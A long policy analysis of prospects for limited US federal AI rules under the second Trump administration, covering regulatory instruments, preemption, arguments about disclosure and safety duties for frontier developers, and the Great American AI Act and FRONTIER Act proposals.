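# Limited federal AI rules under a deregulatory US administration: the case for them and the prospects

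## The prediction and the ways Washington can make a rule

Federal regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States has rested mostly on presidential orders, older laws that apply to every industry, and promises by companies. Congress has written little law specifically for AI. Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024 on a program of growth and deregulation, and many lawyers, academics and policy analysts concluded that the federal government would now leave AI companies largely alone. Some regretted this because they thought a few narrow rules were worth having. A limited federal rule would be a binding national duty that covers few companies and few risks. For example, it could require developers of the most capable models to tell the government when something goes badly wrong.

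Testing the prediction takes some care, because a good deal of what presidents announce about AI binds nobody outside the government.

### What forecasters expected

Most of the prediction is already in Brookings' *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024), which appeared nine days after the election. Brookings expected Trump to repeal Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to steer the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, toward a more hands-off approach. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the same repeal in *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024), plus new limits on what agencies could do about AI. According to Mintz's *AI Under Second Trump Administration* (2024), Trump's allies were already drafting an order that would direct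 agencies to review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations."

In early December Trump named the venture capitalist David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar. Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway, in *US Federal Regulation of AI Is Likely To Be Lighter*, a note from the law firm Skadden, took the appointment as one more sign of a "light regulatory touch." They found it hard to imagine a comprehensive federal AI law in the near term and expected the states to regulate instead. Roberts (2024) made the most specific prediction in *What to Expect in 2025*. He did not expect "any federal agencies to issue regulations restricting AI use or development" in 2025, with one possible exception, a pending proposal to make callers disclose AI-generated calls, and he thought even that unlikely. The computer scientist James Landay, in Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025* (2024), expected "less regulation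 of AI in the United States," with any regulation coming from the European Union and the states.

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School and a former counsel to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), thought some rules were worthwhile. In an essay that also ran as Fair Observer's *Even Under Trump, AI Governance Is Here to Stay* (2025), he predicted that "industry self-regulation" would be the catchphrase of the next four years. He believed companies had sound commercial reasons to govern AI well. But private schemes can fail, and a careless competitor can gain by ignoring them, so he still saw a need for "regulatory sanctions and government-defined rules, at least as a backstop." He also pointed out that Biden's approach had consisted largely of "soft law," meaning standards and incentives rather than commands. If he is right, a lack of binding federal rules under Trump would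 be only a small change.

The agreement among these forecasters is less impressive than their number suggests, because nearly all of them were reading the same few documents. The Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order. Russell Vought, Trump's choice to run the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had held the same post in Trump's first term, when he told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth," as Covington lawyers recalled in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. AI Policy Expectations in the Trump Administration, GOP Congress* (2024).

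A few people read them differently. In GZERO Media's *5 AI trends to watch in 2025*, Mina Narayanan, a research analyst at Georgetown University, expected a lighter touch but no major shift. Three days before the inauguration, Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2025) argued in *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside* that Trump's approach would be more sophisticated than some expected. The majority still expected Washington to act in some areas. Brookings and Roberts both expected tighter controls on technology exports, and Covington's lawyers expected Congress to keep working on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. The prediction is therefore best read as covering only duties on companies that build AI and sell it in the United States.

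### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal bodies. Much of this was study and guidance, but in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model," roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Until Commerce set other criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or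 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a standing rule that September, but issued no final version before Biden left office.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 items ranging from climate policy to the line of succession at the Agriculture Department, and Trump gave no reason specific to AI. Days later he ordered Sacks and two other advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order, according to the text in the Federal Register (2025). The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute on which Biden had based the reporting duty, so the power he had used remained in law.

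### Four instruments, and one duty in each

Washington has four main ways to get AI companies to do something, and they differ in how hard they are to put in place and to undo.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Anyone Congress names, including private companies | Congress, by another statute; courts, if it violates the Constitution |
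| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it | Companies and people within that statute's reach | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress; courts |
| Executive order | The president alone | Federal agencies | Any later president, at once; Congress or courts in some cases |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at the White House's request | Nobody, as a matter of law | The company, at any time |

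Suppose that a developer discovers that one of its models has helped an outsider break into the control system of a water utility.

With a statute, Congress would decide in advance what counts as a serious incident, which developers must report it, to which office, how fast, and what the fine is for not reporting. A statute must pass both chambers, which is why most AI bills fail. But once enacted, the duty to report survives a change of president, and an official who dislikes it cannot repeal it.

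An agency could impose much the same duty, but only if a statute authorizes it. The closest real example is the rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Commerce relied on a clause of the Defense Production Act that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Companies above the threshold would have notified Commerce of large training runs every quarter, then answered its questions within 30 days. Those questions could have covered safety and reliability, so Commerce could have asked about the water utility. But the proposal did not require companies to report an incident when it happened. A developer that filed its notice on 15 April and found the break-in on 16 April might have had nothing to send until July, and its answers might not have arrived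 until August.

In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump directed the FCC chair to open a proceeding on a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models," according to Covington. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications, and it too would need a statute giving it authority over AI developers.

A president could use an executive order to tell every department to report failures in the AI systems it uses, tell agencies to put a reporting clause in their contracts with AI suppliers, or tell the Commerce Department to use whatever power it already has. Biden took the last route. But an executive order cannot oblige a private developer to report a break-in unless a statute authorizes it.

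Under a voluntary commitment, the developer has promised to call. Leading AI companies made promises about safety and testing to the Biden administration in July 2023, and after the election Brookings wondered how the Trump White House would interpret them. If the developer says nothing about the water utility, it has broken its promise, and its reputation may suffer once the public finds out. A regulator could perhaps argue that the promise deceived customers. But the company with the most embarrassing incident has the strongest reason to keep quiet, and that is when a report matters most.

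### How an agency makes a rule

Agency rules matter a good deal to the prediction because few people expected much from Congress. Agencies make these rules through notice and comment, a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey, 2017) explains that the Act applies to every federal agency. *Engaging in Regulation* (Dudley) sets out the usual stages. The agency drafts a rule, and the White House coordinates a review of the draft by other agencies. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes comments from anyone, and revises the text in response. After a second White House review, it publishes the final rule. The comment period usually lasts 30 to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), and Commerce allowed 30 days for its AI proposal.

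An agency has to base its final rule on the record that public comments help create, and companies can sue if it does not. Courts can strike down a rule on grounds that include the agency going beyond its statute, skipping a required step or violating a constitutional right (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The same procedure protects a finished rule, because a new administration generally has to propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons. A proposed rule does not have this protection, and Commerce's AI reporting rule was still a proposal when Biden left office.

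The White House review takes place in OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), under an order that Bill Clinton signed in 1993. It covers "significant" rules, which include those likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million and those that raise "novel legal or policy issues." Harvard EELP lists further tests. The agency must then weigh a significant rule's costs against its benefits. Commerce classed its AI reporting rule as significant even though it expected the rule to reach at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours of work a year. That work would cost far less than $100 million, so the rule presumably qualified by raising novel issues. A limited rule about frontier AI can therefore cost very little and still need the White House's approval. Since January 2025, agencies have also been under Trump's order to identify ten existing rules for repeal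 for each new one.

An agency can withdraw a rule at this stage with little explanation. Commerce sent OIRA a rule on AI exports on 26 February 2026, and on 13 March OIRA announced that Commerce had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. An official said only that the discussions had been preliminary.

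Commerce is a cabinet department, and the president can dismiss its head. Congress meant independent agencies such as the FCC and the FTC to have more independence from the president, with several commissioners on fixed terms, and Clinton's order did not require them to send their rules to OIRA. Biden kept this distinction in his AI order, writing that cabinet secretaries "shall" act and that independent agencies "are encouraged" to. Trump narrowed it in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which told independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review too. They can no longer be expected to issue an AI rule that the White House opposes.

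The courts have also made the agency route harder. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes how recent Supreme Court decisions made it easier for companies to challenge rules and ended judges' general practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. An agency that stretches a 1950 defense law to cover chatbots now takes a larger legal risk than it would have a few years ago.

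### Preemption: floor or ceiling

States can make rules too, and the forecasters expected them to. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Hung (2026) begins a discussion of the types of preemption with this clause.

How much state law is overridden depends mainly on what Congress writes. Suppose a federal statute gives developers ten days to report the break-in at the water utility. If the statute is a floor, a state may still require a report within three days. If it is a ceiling, no state may set a deadline shorter than ten days, and any shorter deadline already in state law no longer applies. Brookings noted in 2024 that Congress could also pass "negative laws," which stop states from regulating without imposing any federal duty.

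A president who tries to preempt state law without Congress has a much weaker legal case. Platte Institute's *Changes in AI Regulations* says that federal courts have historically treated preemption as primarily a matter for Congress. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) says it is "far from certain" that the push in Trump's December 2025 order will succeed.

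### What would count for and against the prediction

The prediction fails if the federal government puts a binding duty on AI developers. This means a statute in force or a final agency rule that requires them to do something about the risks of their models and penalizes them if they do not. One reporting requirement for five companies would be enough, since the question is whether even limited rules can be expected. Speeches, bills passed by only one chamber, proposed rules, and agreements between companies and the White House do not count, although they may make a later rule more likely. Every rulemaking that an agency halts or withdraws is evidence for the prediction, and so is a statute that preempts state AI laws without replacing them.

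Some cases are harder to score. Export controls bind American chip sellers, but the forecasters expected those. A clause in a government contract binds only the companies that want the contract. A statute against deepfakes may bind the websites that host the images rather than model developers. Covington's lawyers had already named one such bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, as likely to come up in the new Congress. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether a developer may lawfully stop the practice in question, because if it may, there is no rule yet.

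The forecasts also covered different periods. Roberts spoke only of 2025, so a rule in 2026 would contradict the broader expectation about Trump's whole term but not his forecast. The prediction about the states needs to be judged separately. R Street left open whether Republicans would defer to "states' rights" or override state AI laws. If they override them, the forecasters could be right that Washington would spare the companies federal rules but wrong that it would leave the matter to the states.

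## Arguments for and against a few narrow federal rules

A lack of federal rules for AI developers would be bad only if some rules would do more good than harm. Supporters and opponents of federal rules are closer on that question than their slogans suggest. Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked Congress for an AI statute in 2026. That summer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a regulator and listed ways to restrain it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much discretion to give officials and what to do about state law.

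The usual arguments for limited rules support different rules. If developers disclose too little, for example, that is a reason to make them publish test results, but it doesn't by itself justify letting an official stop a release.

### Harm to people outside the market

In the water utility example, the households that lose their supply did not build or buy the model that helped the intruder, or accept its terms of use. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders like these an externality. The argument for regulation is that some AI failures would injure people who have no dealings with the developer. The developer would not pay for all of the damage, because victims may be unable to trace it to the model and because the largest losses could exceed everything the company owns. A company that escapes part of the cost of an accident will spend too little on preventing it. On this argument,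 the government should therefore require more care or make the company bear more of the cost.

Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, applies this reasoning to four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It chose them because each could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares advanced models to cars, airplanes and drugs. He says a modern economy needs all of these, but they can kill many people if companies design them badly.

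The argument supports duties that change what a developer does, such as testing for these dangers, fixing the problems found and protecting the model's weights from theft. It only indirectly supports requiring developers to publish a safety framework, because a framework protects people only if someone acts on it. It does not support rules about faults that paying customers can see and avoid themselves.

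Skeptics answer that existing law already holds companies liable. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, argues this in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, his 2025 proposal for a federal statute. Courts apply the common law, judge-made rules on matters such as negligence, to AI systems. They have traditionally not applied it to internet services, which Section 230 shields from liability. Ball concludes that "accountability" needs no new laws. NetChoice, a technology trade group, points out that many harms people fear from AI, such as cyber theft, are already crimes. Cato's *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (Huddleston 2026) puts checking existing rules first among four principles for AI policy.

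Lawsuits work well when a harm is common, easy to trace and small enough for the defendant to pay. The dangers on Anthropic's list may meet none of these conditions. Victims also have to show what the developer knew and did, which they may be unable to do without records. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to the Cato Institute's own guide to the draft, the bill's reporting duties would make companies "show their work" and leave a paper trail, so that regulators could later tell negligence from an accident nobody could have foreseen. Ball's own proposal also includes disclosure duties. The appeal to existing law is therefore a good argument against writing a new liability code for AI but gives little reason to oppose a duty to record and publish safety tests.

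### What developers know and others cannot see

A developer knows which dangerous tasks its model completed in testing and how often the safeguards failed. Customers, insurers, judges and members of Congress know only what the developer tells them, and it has commercial reasons to leave out bad news. Without the facts, insurers cannot price the risk and Congress cannot legislate sensibly about it. This is an argument for a law requiring developers to disclose the facts and requiring someone independent to check them.

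In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the organization Fathom complains that the public relies "almost entirely" on what developers choose to reveal. Fathom has a stake in one proposed remedy, since it helped devise the private auditing bodies that the Great American AI Act would use. But the largest developers say something similar. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that policymakers have limited visibility into how much AI is already speeding up AI development.

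This argument supports published safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and protection for employees who raise concerns, but not a power to block models or dictate how they are trained. It can also extend beyond catastrophic risk. Ball wants developers of widely used chatbots to publish how they intend their models to behave, including any changes they make for children, but he would let the companies choose that behavior.

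A company can meet a disclosure requirement and still reveal very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, therefore wants the Commerce Department to set a minimum standard of quality for these frameworks.

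A 2025 Cato Institute article describes the case for letting companies police themselves instead of imposing federal rules. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Meta have internal ethics practices, and the industry has a certification standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that covers matters such as transparency. In a 2024 survey, 57% of Americans said businesses should be open about how they use AI in order to ease public concern, and the argument is that companies that care about their image will respond. The article also raises the question of whether this will be enough to avoid a calamity.

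Markets reward AI companies for safety only if buyers can tell which companies are safe, and mostly they cannot. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. ARI campaigns for regulation and chose its evidence to support that position. Even so, OpenAI agrees that the world needs more than voluntary commitments, and Anthropic writes that "self-assessment is not enough."

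Independent checking has its own incentive problem. Bullock predicts that if developers hire and pay their auditors, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more hopeful, because under the bill he supports an auditor could lose its license for shoddy work. But he also expects developers to avoid auditors who are slow or expensive, which is much the same pressure that worries Bullock. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random, and that the industry could pay them from a common fund. These ideas seem better suited to the problem than relying on auditors' reputations alone.

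### Competition at home and with China

Testing takes time, and customers notice a late model sooner than a badly tested one. A developer that spends another month on tests may lose business to a rival that does not, even if both would prefer to test. If the law makes both test, neither loses business to the other by being careful. OpenAI expects this competitive pressure to grow as AI speeds up AI development, and says no single lab should decide the pace.

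This reasoning supports a common minimum standard with real penalties. A law that lets each company write its own safety standard does not solve the problem, because a careless company can write a lax standard and obey it. A law that leaves out a serious competitor does not solve it either. King found such a gap in the FRONTIER Act, the successor to the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The act's strictest tier applies only to companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and stay outside it.

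Critics suspect that large developers like rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Cato's Juan Londoño argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that if officials decide when a model is safe enough to release, the industry will probably capture the regulator, and politicians will use it to punish companies they dislike.

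Size thresholds can spare small companies the cost of compliance. Anthropic proposes covering only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company at the revenue limit would pay 4% of its AI revenue. A start-up with $2 million in revenue could not afford that, but it would be exempt.

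Thresholds do little to limit influence over what the rules contain. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods and assessors on which the rest of the plan depends. A skeptic would expect this, since preemption benefits a developer immediately. ARI's remedy is to let the laboratories advise while the government sets the standards, but this revives Londoño's fear of political control. Anthropic proposes safeguards that offer some protection, such as limiting the agency to acting on listed violations or requiring it to ask a court before imposing any remedy. These safeguards matter more for rules that let someone block a release than for a duty to report an incident within 15 days, which gives an official, or a friendly company, much less power to abuse.

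The competition argument also applies only within the United States, because an American rule does not bind a Chinese developer. In a February 2026 article published by his office, Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, warned that slowing innovation would let China write "the rules for the next century." In 2024, the R Street Institute cited a claim from a report from Trump's first term that America's market-oriented approach would beat state-directed ones. Both positions rest on the view that the American lead is valuable, that rules would shrink it, and that China would not slow down in return.

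One common reply is that China regulates too. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) describes a Chinese system with strict central safety rules and more freedom to innovate, and observes that China has been catching up. This shows that safety rules need not stop a country from advancing, though China might have caught up faster without them.

The risk of delay depends on the duty. Liccardo was answering a call for a moratorium on building data centers, which is much more restrictive than a duty to file a report. Developers can publish a framework without delaying a release, but a government evaluation before release might delay it. OpenAI proposes limiting the wait by law and letting a developer go ahead without penalty if the government misses its deadline. Security duties may even help the US compete with China, because a foreign government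 that steals a model's weights gets the result of the research without paying for it. Fear of China is therefore a reason to avoid long reviews before release but to favor rules against theft.

### One national market and many state laws

The arguments so far would justify a state law as easily as a federal one. The case for a federal law rests on developers selling much the same model in every state. Training a separate version for each would be expensive, so a developer is likely to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. People in other states then live under rules they had no vote on. Where state laws conflict or overlap, companies pay for extra paperwork that makes nobody safer. Congress should therefore set the rules for the model itself.

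People with different aims make this argument. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. An essay in Tech Policy Press adds that the states quickest to regulate also have the highest rates of AI use, so their laws may keep the technology from Americans who haven't adopted it yet. Obernolte and Trahan, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, worry more about people whose states offer no protection, and object to safeguards "that depend on your zip code."

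The argument supports a uniform duty on developers, but it does not settle how strict that duty should be. A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules in their place would be as uniform as a demanding federal code. The argument also does not justify overriding state laws on how a local school or clinic uses AI. Cato's guide compares this division of authority to the one for cars, where federal rules cover manufacture and state rules cover driving. The line is harder to draw for software. Bullock points out that some state laws protecting children from chatbots apply to the companies that operate the chatbots, but to comply, those companies might have to change how the model was trained.

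The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in September 2025 that no state was about to set national policy for the whole AI industry, and that state proposals aimed at developers dealt largely with transparency. It thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary, though it saw model development as the strongest case for federal rules. New York and Illinois have since joined California in passing laws on frontier safety. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that similar state laws can add up to a national standard in practice. If so, the patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is fairly mild for now, and preempting it is less urgent than OpenAI suggests. Lehane worries more about what the states may add later.

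Ball objects mostly to state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. He proposes a three-year pause on new state laws that would regulate AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. In his draft statute, he says that rules on how developers design and train models burden interstate commerce and hurt start-ups in particular. A federal rule on catastrophic risk would therefore be an odd thing to offer in exchange for pausing those laws.

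Supporters of a federal rule disagree about whether it should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, wants a strong floor. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, insists on a "unifying, preemptive statute." OpenAI wants state laws preempted once a comprehensive federal framework covers the same frontier risks. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal regime is at least as strong as its own proposals, and then only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. ARI also demands a strong federal regime first and would limit preemption in much the same way, with some identical wording. The Institute for Law & AI prefers to expand preemption over years, one narrow category of state law at a time. A floor would lose some of the benefit of uniformity, because developers would still have to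 follow the strictest state's law, but it would let states act on dangers that Congress had missed.

### National security and the question of timing

The federal government has a stronger claim to regulate AI where it threatens national security. OpenAI lists federal resources that companies lack, including classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense. States also lack most of these resources, and Lehane argues that they should not make security decisions for the whole country. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, also want Congress rather than the states to control AI because it is so central to security and foreign relations.

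Bullock turns this into an argument for starting now:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country may need serious regulation.
3. Only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional role to carry that out.
4. An agency cannot acquire the necessary skill in days or even months.
5. So Washington should begin building that skill as soon as possible.

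The argument best supports confidential reports to a federal office, government testing, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models. It supports public disclosure less strongly because some test results would help attackers, though Anthropic's proposal lets companies redact such details. Congress could also build much of the expertise by funding it, without imposing any duty on developers, but funding alone would not give the government experience of regulating. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Department may not make good use of new powers, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

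Events in 2026 gave the security argument support from people who usually oppose regulation. In June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users for several weeks. Bullock and Londoño objected that the government had acted without a clear standard or due process. Londoño called the result possibly worse than a formal licensing system, under which the government would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals. The Cato Institute concluded that light regulation can help innovation when it replaces unpredictable intervention. In Fortune (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also asked for "statutory clarity". But a statute would provide this only if it also limited older powers such as export controls. If Congress only added a reporting duty, the White House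 could still restrict a model as it restricted Fable 5.

A rule written too early may regulate the wrong thing. Amodei describes this objection fairly, although he now wants binding rules. Citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law could have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Huddleston compares predicting the course of AI in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996. Adam Thierer of R Street told a House committee in September 2025 that Europe had a "regulate-first" philosophy, while America's was "try-first." Even so, Londono wrote in May 2026 that a light touch did not require the administration to do nothing.

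Rules based on compute thresholds can quickly become outdated. Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed 10^25 and said that dangerous models may eventually need less computing, so Congress might later want a threshold based on capabilities. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26 and, according to King, lets officials raise the number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, some of the most dangerous ones could fall outside the law.

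Waiting is also risky. Amodei describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Disclosure is one way to act before the effects are clear. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presented it as an interim step while experts worked out standards. Axios (2025) reported that the company opposed rigid government standards at the time, arguing that testing methods go out of date within months. A year later Amodei judged that the risks had become clear enough for mandatory testing. Someone can reasonably accept his 2025 argument for disclosure and still doubt that testing methods have improved enough since then to be used to decide which models may be released.

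Congress could also leave the technical details to an agency or to licensed auditors, as King recommends. But this gives officials the discretion that Londoño distrusts, and Bullock doubts that the courts would let them extend it. Another option is an expiry date. Most of the Great American AI Act's main provisions would lapse after three years, but the Cato Institute thought this too short for a system that companies would have to plan around. A short list of fixed duties with a regular review of the thresholds seems the best compromise, since a duty to report stolen weights, for example, is unlikely to go out of date soon.

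### When a rule would pay for itself

Simple arithmetic can help identify which of these disputes matter most, though it cannot settle them. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that six firms each pay $20 million a year to comply with a rule, or $120 million in total, and that the rule cuts by a tenth the chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion. If the yearly chance of that accident without the rule is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p* × $100 billion, or *p* × $10 billion, a year. This exceeds the $120 million cost of compliance if *p* is above 1.2%, or about one such accident every 83 years.

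Delays would add to the cost. If each firm releases two major models a year, and the rule holds each one back for two weeks at a cost to the firm and its users of $25 million a week, the delays cost $600 million a year. That is five times the cost of compliance and brings the total to $720 million. The rule is then worth its cost only if the yearly chance exceeds 7.2%, or about one accident every 14 years.

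| Assumptions | Total yearly cost | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $120 million | 1.2% |
| Two-week delays added | $720 million | 7.2% |
| No delays, but the rule cuts the chance by only a hundredth | $120 million | 12% |
| No delays, but the accident costs $1 trillion | $120 million | 0.12% |
| Two-week delays and a $1 trillion accident | $720 million | 0.72% |

In the original example, every extra $100 million in yearly delay costs raises the break-even chance by one percentage point. If OpenAI's proposed deadline cut the wait to one week, the break-even chance would fall from 7.2% to 4.2%. The calculation should also count only delays that would not happen anyway. If the White House is already holding models back case by case, and a statute would replace those delays with equally long ones, the extra cost of delay is zero and the break-even chance returns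 to 1.2%.

The weakest number is the assumed one-tenth cut in risk. Nobody has measured how much a published framework or an audit lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and a disclosure rule may well lower it by less than a tenth. Such a rule may also cost far less than $20 million per firm. Commerce expected its 2024 reporting proposal to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million a year at $200 an hour. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a rule with that cost would break even by removing one-thousandth of the risk. A skeptic who thinks reporting does almost nothing may still have reason to accept a reporting rule, but should ask for much better evidence before agreeing to a review that delays releases.

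### Rules too weak for the danger

Some advocates of regulation think narrow rules could do harm because they are narrow. A developer could legally release a dangerous model as long as it published an honest account of the model and reported every incident on time. If the model then caused an irreversible catastrophe, a fine would be little help. ARI complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It wants independent standards, tests that models must pass before release, and a clear procedure for stopping a deployment. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models. A 2026 Brookings article goes further, proposing that every frontier model require a license based on an independent audit.

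Bullock adds that a modest law could block a better one. State legislatures have passed AI safety laws much more easily than Congress has. If Congress preempts state laws, it may lock in a framework that was good enough for 2026 and then fail to update it as models become more dangerous. Bullock also thought the Great American AI Act would have displaced some state laws meant to protect children, while containing no child-safety provisions of its own. He considered the bill's federal duties the best yet proposed, but judged that the bill as drafted would do more harm than good.

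Defenders of modest rules can point to what state legislatures have passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law. A modest federal law would also create trained officials and a record of incidents, and a later Congress could draw on both. But a law that mostly repeats what companies already do will not change their behavior much, though it may stop them from abandoning those practices later.

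The danger of blocking stronger rules comes mainly from preemption, and a federal floor would largely avoid it. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act, and King reports that Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." They had also revised other parts, so the narrower preemption may not fully explain Bullock's change of mind. But a floor would displace less state law, which gives the industry less reason to support it. Relief from state laws is the main thing Congress can offer developers in return for new duties, and Ball describes his own disclosure rules as a modest burden in exchange for three years of that relief.

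## What the proposed federal rules would require

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have written an unusually detailed proposal to exchange new duties for relief from state law. They have produced three versions: a discussion draft in June 2026, the FRONTIER Act in July, and changes that Trahan announced on 19 November. Their treatment of state law has changed from a three-year ban on state rules about AI development to a federal floor.

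### The June draft

The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Its first title deals with frontier AI. The draft also covers workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors took some of this from older bills, as DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains.

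Developers would have had to disclose how they manage severe risks, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and deal with independent verification organizations, the private auditing bodies that Fathom helped devise. Violations would have carried civil penalties. Corsummit.netlify.app (2026) puts the threshold for the safety framework at $500 million in annual revenue from AI products. This figure needs some caution because the site dates the draft to 5 June, a day after Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on it.

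In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. DLA Piper thought the ban would not affect state laws that apply after a model's release or to businesses in general, including laws on companion chatbots, but might override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such frontier safety laws. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing because the sponsors named those three laws as targets a month later. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the newspaper that the draft would replace minimum standards set by states with a federal maximum.

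### Who must do what under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concentrates on frontier models and drops most of the other subjects in the June draft. The July bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as any company that has trained one or started to. It groups developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

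| Tier | Size test, over the past 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A public report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
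| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

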